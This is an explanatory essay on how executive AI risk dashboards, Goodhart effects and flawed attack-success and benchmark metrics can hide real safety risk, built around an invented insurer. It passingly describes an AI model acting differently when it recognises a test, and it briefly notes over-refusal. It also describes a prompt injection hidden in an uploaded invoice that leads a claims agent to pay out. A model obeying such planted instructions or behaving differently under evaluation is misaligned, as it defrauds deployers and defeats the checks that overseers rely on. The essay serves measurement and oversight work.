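# Executive AI risk dashboards: how summary metrics change what safety teams measure and fix

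## What an executive AI risk dashboard shows

An executive AI risk dashboard is a short, recurring report that a company's executives or directors use to judge how safe its AI systems are and decide what to do about them. These companies are AI deployers, meaning organisations that use AI in their own operations or products, whether or not they built the underlying model. Examples include a bank with a fraud detector and a hospital that licenses a transcription tool. Few of the dashboard's readers have time to go through test logs or question the engineers, so most rely instead on a handful of numbers, often with a colour rating.

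Consultants publish templates for such reports. *AI Governance Board Reporting* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a quarterly document of five to ten pages. The first page shows a "risk posture" rated green, yellow or red, and five figures: the share of planned AI uses now in production, the number of incidents, a compliance score, the financial return on AI, and the number of open critical risks. The compliance score is the percentage of systems that pass a governance checklist, with a target of 100%. The page also lists up to three decisions for the board, such as whether to approve a budget or accept a risk. O'Connor's firm sells the service of preparing these reports, so the template is evidence only of what consultants recommend. None of the five figures comes from attacking the systems to test their defenses.

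### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer has two AI systems that deal with customers. An assistant answers their questions, and an agent reads claims and can pay small ones without a person's approval. The company's register lists 50 AI systems in total, and the rest are internal tools such as document sorters. The company's dashboard has four lines.

| Line on the dashboard | What it counts | Who supplies it | Decision it feeds |
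|---|---|---|---|
| Systems assessed: 96% | 48 of the 50 registered systems have a completed risk assessment | Governance staff, from forms that product teams fill in | Whether a system may launch |
| Attack success: 2% | 10 of 500 test prompts made a system break its rules | Testers on the safety team | Whether to launch an update or give the agent more authority |
| Median time to close a finding: 12 days | Half of the findings closed this quarter took 12 days or less | Engineers who close the tickets; the tracking software does the sum | How many engineers to assign to fixes |
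| Incidents: 3 | Harmful events in live use that someone reported and staff confirmed | Customer-service and security staff | Next year's safety budget |

Each line is an indicator, a measurement that the company treats as a sign of something harder to measure. The insurer's staff can't directly observe how likely the claims agent is to pay a fraudster next month, so they count prompts and tickets instead.

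The 2% comes from an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system does under stated conditions. This one uses 500 prompts written to trick the assistant or the agent, and a rule for deciding when a reply counts as a breach. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that make a system break its rules. Testers record a finding when they discover a safety problem that a team is expected to fix, such as the claims agent obeying an instruction hidden in an uploaded repair invoice. In an incident, harm has already occurred in live use.

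A target is the value executives ask a team to reach on an indicator. For example, the insurer's chief operating officer might want the median closing time under 14 days. A threshold is a value at which the indicator's status or the required action changes. If attack success above 5% turns the line red and blocks the next release, 5% is a threshold. The same number often serves as both.

The numbers matter inside the company because the decisions in the last column are ordinary management decisions. A red line can delay a product that the sales department has already promised. A slow closing time can get the safety team two more engineers, or keep its manager from getting a good review. Once an indicator is written into a manager's objectives or bonus, it also affects pay, and the people who supply the number have a personal stake in it.

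### From the test log to the boardroom

The tester writes a page describing the attack that used the hidden instruction in the repair invoice, with screenshots and a guess at how much money a fraudster could take. An engineer changes the agent's input filter and closes the ticket after nine days. A governance analyst exports the quarter's tickets and computes the median time to close them. The head of risk copies the result, "12 days", onto a slide. The executive committee looks at the slide for a minute or two, and a board committee sees it the following month. The invoice attack is one of many tickets behind that figure, and the directors cannot tell from it that the attack happened.

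*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this reporting chain should look, borrowing from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Every risk has a risk owner, a senior manager who is accountable for it. A central risk function tracks the risks, challenges the owners and prepares the information that goes to senior management and the board. Its head, often called the chief risk officer, should own none of the risks, because owners under deadline pressure are poor critics of their own decisions. Internal auditors check the whole arrangement and report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers they examine. The dashboard is in effect an extract from the framework's risk register, a continuously updated record of each risk with its owner, its indicators and the plan for dealing with it.

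The framework is for companies that develop the most capable models, so applying it to an insurer is an inference, but a small one, because the roles come from ordinary corporate risk management. The same is true of its warning about reporting up through management. Campos and colleagues argue that when managers at every level have reasons to perform well and report good news, bad news drops out on the way up, so leaders get a small fraction of the information they need and systematically underestimate the risk. This can happen without anyone lying, if each manager picks the more encouraging of two fair descriptions.

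Some loss of detail is deliberate. O'Connor advises companies never to show directors raw model metrics, but to translate them into money, customers or legal exposure. This is sensible for busy readers, but it adds another person who decides what a test result means before the board hears of it.

### What boards actually receive

Survey evidence suggests that most boards do not yet get anything like the insurer's four lines. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, 62% of 146 respondents reported that their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI, and 49% that it had assessed the risks. Only 6%, or nine respondents, reported established metrics for management's reporting. Only 23% reported an audit of where the company was using AI. Without such an audit, a figure such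 as "96% of systems assessed" has an uncertain denominator.

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, December 2025) gives a higher but still small figure, reporting that about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics. It takes the figure from NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), which, like the public-company survey, asked what boards had done. The 15% may therefore count boards that set up metrics rather than boards that receive a report every quarter.

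For *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), the consultancy Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 26% reported that AI is on the agenda of every board meeting, while in more than 40% of organisations it comes up rarely or only when management raises it. The IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of some 670 people who would have to compile the numbers for such discussions. In that survey, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance, more than named any other difficulty. That survey is now more than two years old, and practice may have changed since.

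Advisers' views on what boards should see are easier to establish. McKinsey's list includes override rates (how often staff overrule an AI system), the results of backup drills and the share of processes that use AI. Protiviti suggests the share of major AI projects that went through a formal risk review and the frequency and severity of problems escalated to the board. It also suggests "management confidence in responsible AI deployment", which is an odd indicator for a board because the board is supposed to check management.

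None of this evidence, including the surveys, shows what executives below board level receive, although a dashboard probably has more daily influence there. The insurer is a plausible company but shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Risk managers distinguish key risk indicators, which measure how large a risk is or is becoming, from key control indicators, which measure how well a safeguard is working. Strictly, neither attack success nor systems assessed is a risk indicator, though both look like one. For a developer of frontier models, Campos and colleagues treat the model's capability as the most important risk indicator, measured for instance by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A control indicator might be the model's score on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, or the number of jailbroken interactions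 per month in live use.

An if-then rule links the risk indicator to the control indicator. The company first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, set high enough to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. Setting any two of the tolerance and the two thresholds determines the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must hold it at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach the required level must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues admit that such numbers are still hard to derive with present methods.

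Carried over to the insurer, the rule needs only multiplication. Let the risk indicator be the largest claim that the agent may pay without a person, and the control indicator the attack success rate. Suppose 1,000 people a quarter try to manipulate the agent, and suppose (generously) that they succeed exactly as often as the test prompts do. Then the most the company should expect to lose is

attempts × attack success rate × payment limit.

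With a limit of $500 and a rate of 2%, that comes to 1,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $10,000 a quarter. If the insurer raises the limit to $5,000 to save staff time, the figure becomes $100,000, although the dashboard still shows 2%. To stay within a tolerance of $10,000 at the higher limit, the insurer would have to reduce the attack success rate to 0.2%, or one success in 500 prompts. Because the dashboard doesn't show the payment limit, its readers can't see that the risk has grown while the rate has stayed the same.

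Even the companies that build the models have mostly not put numbers on these pairs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from the Campos framework. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. On quantitative thresholds for risk indicators, eight of the twelve scored 10% or less, which means their policies barely acknowledged the criterion or didn't address it at all. Policies typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI did better with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It specified a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On quantitative control indicators for deployed models,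 no company scored above 10%, and none had committed to a threshold such as "jailbreak success below 1%".

One reason to read these scores with care is that Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which developed the framework they graded against. They also call that framework aspirational. They graded documents, so a company with strict internal thresholds and a vague public policy would score badly, and one of the documents was an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The finding still matters to deployers because none of the twelve policies contained a numeric safeguard threshold they could copy. An insurer that licensed a model had to choose its own, and whoever chose it was probably also going to report results against it.

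### Goodhart's law, and three ways for a number to improve

The problem that follows is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity" will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He was writing about the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which had seemed dependable until the authorities tried to base policy on it. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, and it is blunter. Goodhart described a tendency for a relation between two quantities to break down, which can happen while the measurement itself stays accurate.

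At the insurer, fast fixes might have accompanied safe systems for years, because a team that manages its work well closes findings quickly. Executives might then notice this and ask for a median closing time under 14 days. If closing times fall, whether safety also improves depends on how the team reduced them. Besides fixing the same problems faster, the team has at least three ways to do this.

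Engineers may stop doing work that the dashboard doesn't record, such as looking for kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet, and fix open findings instead. This is effort diversion, the movement of work from unreported problems to reported ones. It can happen without any dishonesty. The engineers do what their managers asked, the fixes are real, and the work they dropped may even have been worth less than the fixes.

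A team may split one hard finding into a hard part and six trivial ones, then close the six the same afternoon. This lowers the median time to close findings without making any customer safer. Gaming of this kind improves a reported number in ways that do not serve the number's purpose, or that harm it. Every entry in the tracking system is still true under the company's definitions, and the person who split the finding may consider it tidy bookkeeping.

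Falsification, by contrast, means knowingly marking a finding as closed on a day when the fix was not running. An auditor can catch this by comparing the tickets with the software release log. The auditor would find no discrepancy for the engineers who dropped their exploratory testing or the team that split its finding, because all of their dates are correct.

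## How a reported number changes where a safety team spends its time

The insurer's engineers who gave up exploratory testing to close tickets had a fixed number of hours, and their manager asked only about the tickets. Economists have modeled this situation, but they had teachers and factory workers in mind, so applying the model to a safety team is an inference.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing. Earlier models gave the employee a single task, so the main drawback of a strong bonus was the financial risk to the employee. When the employee has two tasks, a bonus also affects how they divide their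 attention between them.

In the model, an employee splits effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort and sees only a noisy measurement of some of the results. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate multiplied by the measured result. Effort is tiring, and in the simplest version how tiring it is depends only on the total, not on which tasks it goes to. The employee therefore spends each hour on the task that earns the most. If one task earns a bonus and the employer can't measure the other, the employee spends no time on the other, even if the bonus is small.

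Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about pay, but their reasoning applies to anything the team wants that depends on the number, such as a good review or an easy meeting with the chief operating officer.

### A team with 100 hours

Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a month and two problems to work on. The dashboard reports progress on the first, say known flaws in the claims agent, and has no line for the second, attacks that nobody has tried yet. If the team spends *a* hours on the reported problem and *b* hours on the unreported one, it avoids this much harm, in arbitrary units:

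6√a + 8√b

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a problem achieves less than the hour before. One more hour avoids about 3/√a units on the reported problem and about 4/√b on the unreported one. The best split makes these amounts equal, because otherwise the team could avoid more by moving time from one problem to the other. They are equal when the team spends 36 hours on the reported problem and 64 on the unreported one, where an extra hour on either avoids about half a unit.

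| Hours on reported problem | Hours on unreported problem | Harm avoided, reported | Harm avoided, unreported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 64 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| 96 | 4 | 59 | 16 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If only the first problem earns credit, the team spends all 100 hours on it. The executives see only the third column, where the number rises from 36 to 60, but total harm avoided falls from 100 to 60.

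The team loses little by moderately favouring the reported problem, but much more by abandoning the other one. Moving the first 28 hours away from the best split reduces the harm avoided by only 4 units, while moving the last 4 hours reduces it by about 15. If reported work earned twice as much credit as unreported work, rather than all the credit, the team would spend about 69 hours on the reported problem and still avoid 94 units of harm.

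The example assumes that the team cares only about credit, knows how productive each kind of work is, and can switch freely between the two kinds. It also assumes that work on one problem doesn't help with the other, and that the reported line is accurate, so the whole loss comes from honest work on the wrong problem. Because it covers a single month, the example leaves out the ratchet effect, where a team holds back because a good result now would raise its next target. It also leaves out the threshold effect, where results cluster just on the passing side of a cut-off.

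Fixing the team's time at 100 hours is the assumption that most favours critics of metrics, since rewards are supposed to make people work harder. But if the team worked only on the reported problem, it would need about 278 hours to avoid 100 units of harm. The reward would have to nearly triple the team's working time for it to avoid as much harm as it did before.

### Why a weak reward can be best

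The obvious remedy is to reward the second task as well. When nobody can measure it, the employer has only one lever left, which is to reduce the reward for the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how far to reduce it. If the measurement of the first task is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate is

value of a little more measured work − (value of a little more unmeasured work × amount of unmeasured work displaced).

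Suppose an extra hour on known flaws is worth $100 to the insurer, an extra hour of exploration is worth $150, and each extra hour on known flaws displaces half an hour of exploration. The best rate to pay for work on known flaws is then $100 minus half of $150, or $25 an hour. If each hour displaces 0.8 hours of exploration instead, the best rate is −$20, so the insurer would do better to discourage the measured work slightly. If the employee dislikes risk, noise in the measurement moves a positive rate closer to zero.

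When fixing known attacks and looking for new ones help each other, the effect reverses, and the reward for fixes should be stronger. An engineer who has just fixed the hidden-instruction attack may be quicker to think of similar attacks, in which case rewarding fixes also encourages some exploration.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-renovation contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail. A job done with no care at all is worthless. They prove that the best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all the effort to finishing on time. The proof assumes that contractors enjoy working up to some limit, and within that limit will divide their time as the customer asks. Without this assumption, a flat fee would produce no work.

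Many safety engineers probably meet that condition, since they chose the job partly because they care about the problem. The other condition fits less well, because a safety team that never explores still does something useful (60 units' worth in the example). The argument therefore supports a weak reward for closing findings more clearly than it supports no reward.

Another option is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only for the easily measured work. The insurer could have one engineer close findings against a target and pay another a fixed salary to look for new attacks. This protects the search for new attacks only if managers can't reassign the second engineer whenever findings take longer to close.

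The 1991 paper offers suggestive evidence. In studies of electronics companies, the harder it was to measure individual salespeople's results, the more likely a company was to employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but they only show who had which contract and could have other explanations.

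Weak rewards are often best, but *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) argues that competition for talent leads companies to use strong ones. A large bonus for measured output appeals most to people who produce a lot of it, so companies raise their bonuses to attract them. Each company would prefer a better balance but would lose these people if it offered one alone. In the model, this competition shifts effort away from long-term investment, cooperation and risk management. The paper's main illustration is Wall Street before 2008. Companies competing for scarce AI engineers may face the same pressure, though that is an extrapolation. A cap on bonuses can restore the balance in the model, unless employers find another, more wasteful way to attract the same people.

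### Surrogation

The team in the 100-hour example knows that the unreported problem matters but neglects it because nobody gets credit for fixing it. People can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and the goal it stands for. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) coined the term surrogation for managers' tendency to act as though the measure were the goal. A head of risk who does this mistakes a 2% attack success rate for the company's level of security. If the rate fell to 1%, they would sincerely tell the board that customers were twice as safe.

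This matters for the remedy. Removing the bonus ought to fix a pure incentive problem, but it may leave a mistaken belief in place.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues paid some participants based on a single measure of a strategic goal and others based on several. Surrogation was more common with the single measure. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because surrogation persisted after the bonus ended, and even when pursuing the measure meant giving up money. The researchers explain it with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing.

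Their follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), tested whether involving people in choosing a strategy reduces surrogation. Participants who chose the strategy surrogated less, but taking part in the deliberation without making the choice had no detectable effect. For the insurer, this suggests that a workshop where engineers discuss the dashboard will do little to reduce surrogation if the executive committee has already decided what the dashboard is for.

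Akinyele (2019) later tested the effect of pay in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asking 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways to cut chemical costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm the very old, the very young and the sick. Half received a fixed amount worth $5, and half received 20% of the savings. On the nine-point scale, the average choice was 4.56 under fixed pay and 6.98 under the bonus, about one standard deviation higher. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

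Akinyele counts the higher choices as surrogation, but the experiment can't distinguish surrogation from greed. Participants with the bonus earned more by saving more, and they could have fully understood what they were doing to the water. The result is better evidence for the incentive mechanism than for surrogation.

Other studies look at what weakens surrogation. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that a flexible measurement system reduced it when the business environment was changing quickly and the investment decisions had opportunity costs. AI security changes quickly, so the result is encouraging for a company willing to revise its indicators. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that letting people explain their decisions in words also reduced surrogation. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*,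 a brain-scanning experiment, participants who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This is only a correlation, but it raises the concern that executives who look at a slide for a minute or two may surrogate more.

Evidence from real companies is weaker. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler (one of the three who coined the term "surrogation") discuss the best-known case in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019). The US bank Wells Fargo wanted long relationships with its customers and tracked them by counting the products each customer held, with a goal of eight. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler blame the measurement system, arguing that quotas and bonuses could not have existed without it. But employees who secretly opened accounts knew they were not building relationships. They were falsifying results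 under pressure, which employees under investigation cited more often than bonuses. If anyone at the bank surrogated, it was more likely the managers who thought it acceptable to open ten poor accounts to get one good one.

Their more successful example is Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group that wanted doctors to stop ordering needless scans and surgery for lower back pain, which usually goes away within a few weeks. It measured how often doctors waited four weeks before recommending scans or surgery. Doctors helped design the strategy, and no one's pay depended on the number. The target was 80% rather than 100%, as a reminder that some patients need treatment immediately. The design follows the research closely, but the evidence that it worked is testimony from people at Intermountain, which Tayler had advised.

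Harris and Tayler also recommend using several measures, as the 2012 experiments would suggest. This helps people remember that no single number is the goal, but it does much less to change incentives if all the measures cover the same work. If the team in the 100-hour example had five indicators for known flaws, it would still have no reason to spend an hour on unknown ones.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

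Incentives and surrogation explain why people pursue a number. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the number can then stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A measured score is the true quality plus some error, so choosing the best score also means choosing a favourable error. Suppose the insurer's team builds ten input filters that each let through exactly 2% of attacks, and tests each on its own random set of 500 prompts. The best of the ten will typically let through about 1% in its test. If the team installs that filter, the dashboard shows an improvement due entirely to chance.

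Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a metric and its goal holds over the usual range of values but fails outside it. For example, among teams that take 10 to 30 days to close a finding, the faster ones may well be better run, but a team that gets its median down to one day has probably stopped testing whether its fixes work.

In causal Goodhart, someone improves a measure without improving what it used to indicate. The insurer might notice that systems with a completed risk assessment have fewer incidents, because the product managers who fill in the form also build more carefully. If the head of risk then hires a contractor to complete the missing forms, the share of systems assessed rises, but the careless teams build as they did before.

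Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A safety team that gets a bonus for each finding it closes could similarly record dozens of trivial findings just to close them.

The first three can happen even when everyone in the company is honest and wants the same thing, so looking for cheats won't uncover them. All four get worse as pressure on the number increases. For example, a team that picks the highest-scoring of a hundred filters can expect luck to inflate the winner's score much more than if it had picked the better of two.

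The classification leaves out surrogation, in which a decision-maker comes to treat the measure as the goal itself. Manheim and Garrabrant define the failure they classify as a breakdown between a measure and the decision-maker's intended goal, which presumes that the decision-maker still has that goal in mind. An executive who has come to think of the attack success rate as security won't notice when the rate stops reflecting it.

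### When diverted effort is a gain

A defender of dashboards could reply that metrics are supposed to have these effects. Executives choose an indicator because they want people to pay attention to it, which leaves less attention for other work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* goes further, arguing that companies hurt themselves by valuing metrics too little, and that at firms such as Google and Amazon the indicators are the strategy. Its evidence is a list of successful companies, which doesn't show that metrics caused their success.

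*Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020), a field study of 27 managers, found that executives design dashboards intending the managers below them to treat the indicators as the strategy. The operational managers believed that performance improved when the indicators matched the company's aims. Their belief is weak evidence of actual improvement, but the point about executives' intention is fair. A junior engineer who closes findings quickly, without thinking about what security means, may be doing what the company needs.

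So moving hours to the reported problem can make the company safer. In the 100-hour example, each hour moved avoids more harm than it did before, until the reported problem has 36 hours. Suppose the team had been ignoring known flaws altogether because it preferred inventing new attacks. It would start at 80 units of harm avoided. If a dashboard pulled it towards known flaws, the total would rise until 36 hours had moved and then fall, but it would stay above 80 until about 92 hours had moved.

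Real safety teams can be in that position. A flaw like the invoice attack, which a fraudster could exploit this week, may deserve the time of an engineer who is three months into a search for a more exotic one. A strong indicator is easiest to justify when the reported problem is badly neglected, the measure covers most of what matters about it, and the work it displaces was worth little. The insurer's executives can't judge the value of the displaced work from a falling closing time, so they would have to ask the engineers what they stopped doing.

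## Choosing indicators: how common AI safety measures can improve while risk does not fall

The insurer's figures can also improve because its staff change how they count. A new set of test prompts or a looser definition of "closed" will move a line on the dashboard even if the safety team spends its hours as before and the claims agent runs on the same software. All four lines have this weakness, as do the benchmark scores that model developers publish, which a company might add as a fifth.

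### Attack success rate

For the insurer,

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ attempts made = 10 ÷ 500 = 2%.

A person, a text-matching program or another language model judges which attempts succeeded. If the prompts were a random sample of the attacks the company will face, the 95% confidence interval around that 2% would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so a drop to seven successes next quarter could easily be due to chance. But testers write the prompts rather than drawing them at random, and the interval doesn't cover the error from writing prompts that don't represent those attacks.

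Suppose 100 of the prompts were documents sent to the claims agent, of which 8 succeeded, and 400 were chat messages to the assistant, of which 2 succeeded. Suppose also that the judge made no mistakes. In each row of the table, the testers change one thing about the measurement, and both AI systems stay the same.

| What the testers change | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 ÷ 500 | 2.0% |
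| Prompt set: 20 documents and 480 chat messages | (20 × 8% + 480 × 0.5%) ÷ 500 | 0.8% |
| Judge: misses half of the breaches | 2% × 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Judge: also flags 1% of safe replies | 2% + 98% × 1% | 3.0% |
| Tries: any success in 10 counts | 1 − 0.98^10 | 18% |
| Tries: any success in 50 counts | 1 − 0.98^50 | 64% |

The last two rows use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries that each succeed with probability p. A fraudster can usually try more than once, so 64% may be a better estimate of the insurer's exposure than 2%.

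Real tries are rarely independent. In one hypothetical system, each of 500 prompts has a 2% chance of working on every try, while in another, ten of the 500 always work and the rest never do. If testers send each prompt once, both systems have a success rate of about 2%. If they send each prompt 50 times and count it as successful when at least one try works, the rate rises to 64% for the first system but stays at 2% for the second. The second system is still no safer, because someone who learns which ten prompts work needs only one try.

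*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable probabilities, and each estimate must be accurate. Published research often fails the first condition. In one study, the researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their attack method and 31% for a rival, but their method had 392 replies per prompt to choose from and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated a test of 160 supposedly harmful requests on an older model, Llama 2. The original study reported a success rate of 31% with one try per request. The repeat test, which used 50 tries per request and a different judge and sampling setting, produced a rate of 83%.

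The number of tries also matters when reading developers' reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives attack success rates on a set of hidden-instruction attacks from the testing company Gray Swan: 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are over 15 tries. A system with the insurer's 2% rate per try would reach 26% over 15 independent tries. An executive who compared the insurer's 2% with Sol's 27% would see a large difference between two systems that might be about equally easy to trick.

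The choice of prompts can raise or lower the figure. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, so a model that answered all ten would look dangerous largely for answering requests that the policy didn't clearly prohibit.

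More often, a company will be tempted to make the opposite mistake and overestimate its improvement. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models told to get past earlier GPT models, and the card notes that those earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. To test whether the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. An insurer that builds its test from last quarter's successful attacks has a more extreme version of the problem, because the old system's attack success rate starts at 100% and the new system's can't be higher.

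Judges make two kinds of mistake, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these combine:

reported rate = share of breaches caught × true rate + share of safe replies flagged × (1 − true rate).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because it makes different mistakes on the two systems, one appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%. False alarms matter especially at the insurer's low rate, because 490 of the 500 replies are safe and wrongly flagging even 1% of them adds about five breaches to the count.

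Lenient judges are the greater danger to customers. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade chatbots for psychological safety, found that a modestly lenient judge can miss nearly all safety failures because it never gives the low scores they deserve. If the insurer switched to a cheaper judge of this kind, its reported attack success rate could fall almost to zero that quarter.

### Benchmark safety score

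A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case,

safety score = items handled safely ÷ items scored.

A benchmark's designers choose its items and define "safely". A company that reports the score usually has no say in either, but it chooses which benchmark to report.

A prominent worry in 2024 was that safety benchmark scores mostly measured general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed that score. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of how well answers suit human preferences that researchers often used to measure alignment. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues warned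 that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They added that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Later research has found problems well beyond ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. Of the benchmarks that defined what they test, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the reviewers single out alignment benchmarks and terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a two-point gain could be due to chance. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark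 Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for researchers to map what such tests can and cannot measure.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often produced weakly correlated rankings, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. But a company can still pick a bias benchmark on which its model does well.

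One such test is BBQ, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. If the insurer's vendor released a model that reasoned better, the insurer's bias score could improve even if the new model was no fairer to customers.

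The format of a test matters too. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of similarity between two benchmarks' rankings than whether the benchmarks shared a subject. Switching from multiple-choice questions to graded conversations therefore changes what is being measured, even if the label on the slide stays the same.

Refusal tests, which reward a model for turning down harmful requests, seem to measure something separate from ability. But the models that scored higher on them tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which penalise turning down harmless requests. An assistant that refused half of all questions about claims would improve the insurer's refusal score but leave many honest customers without an answer.

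### Reporting the best of many versions

Developers can also improve a score by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

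The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change its score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, as they should for identical models, but a developer who could discard the lower score would gain 17 points and several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, so a developer who keeps only the highest score may also be choosing a better version.

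The benefit to a developer of testing many versions is less certain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena measures preference rather than safety, so extending the result to safety scores is an inference. The statistics are the same as for the insurer's ten input filters, where the best score was due entirely to chance. If a vendor tested 20 versions of a model on a safety benchmark and published the highest score, the insurer should expect a somewhat lower score when it repeated the test. It would also need to check that it had bought the version that earned the published score.

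### When a model recognises the test

Attack tests and benchmarks rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as with customers. Language models can now often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity in all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

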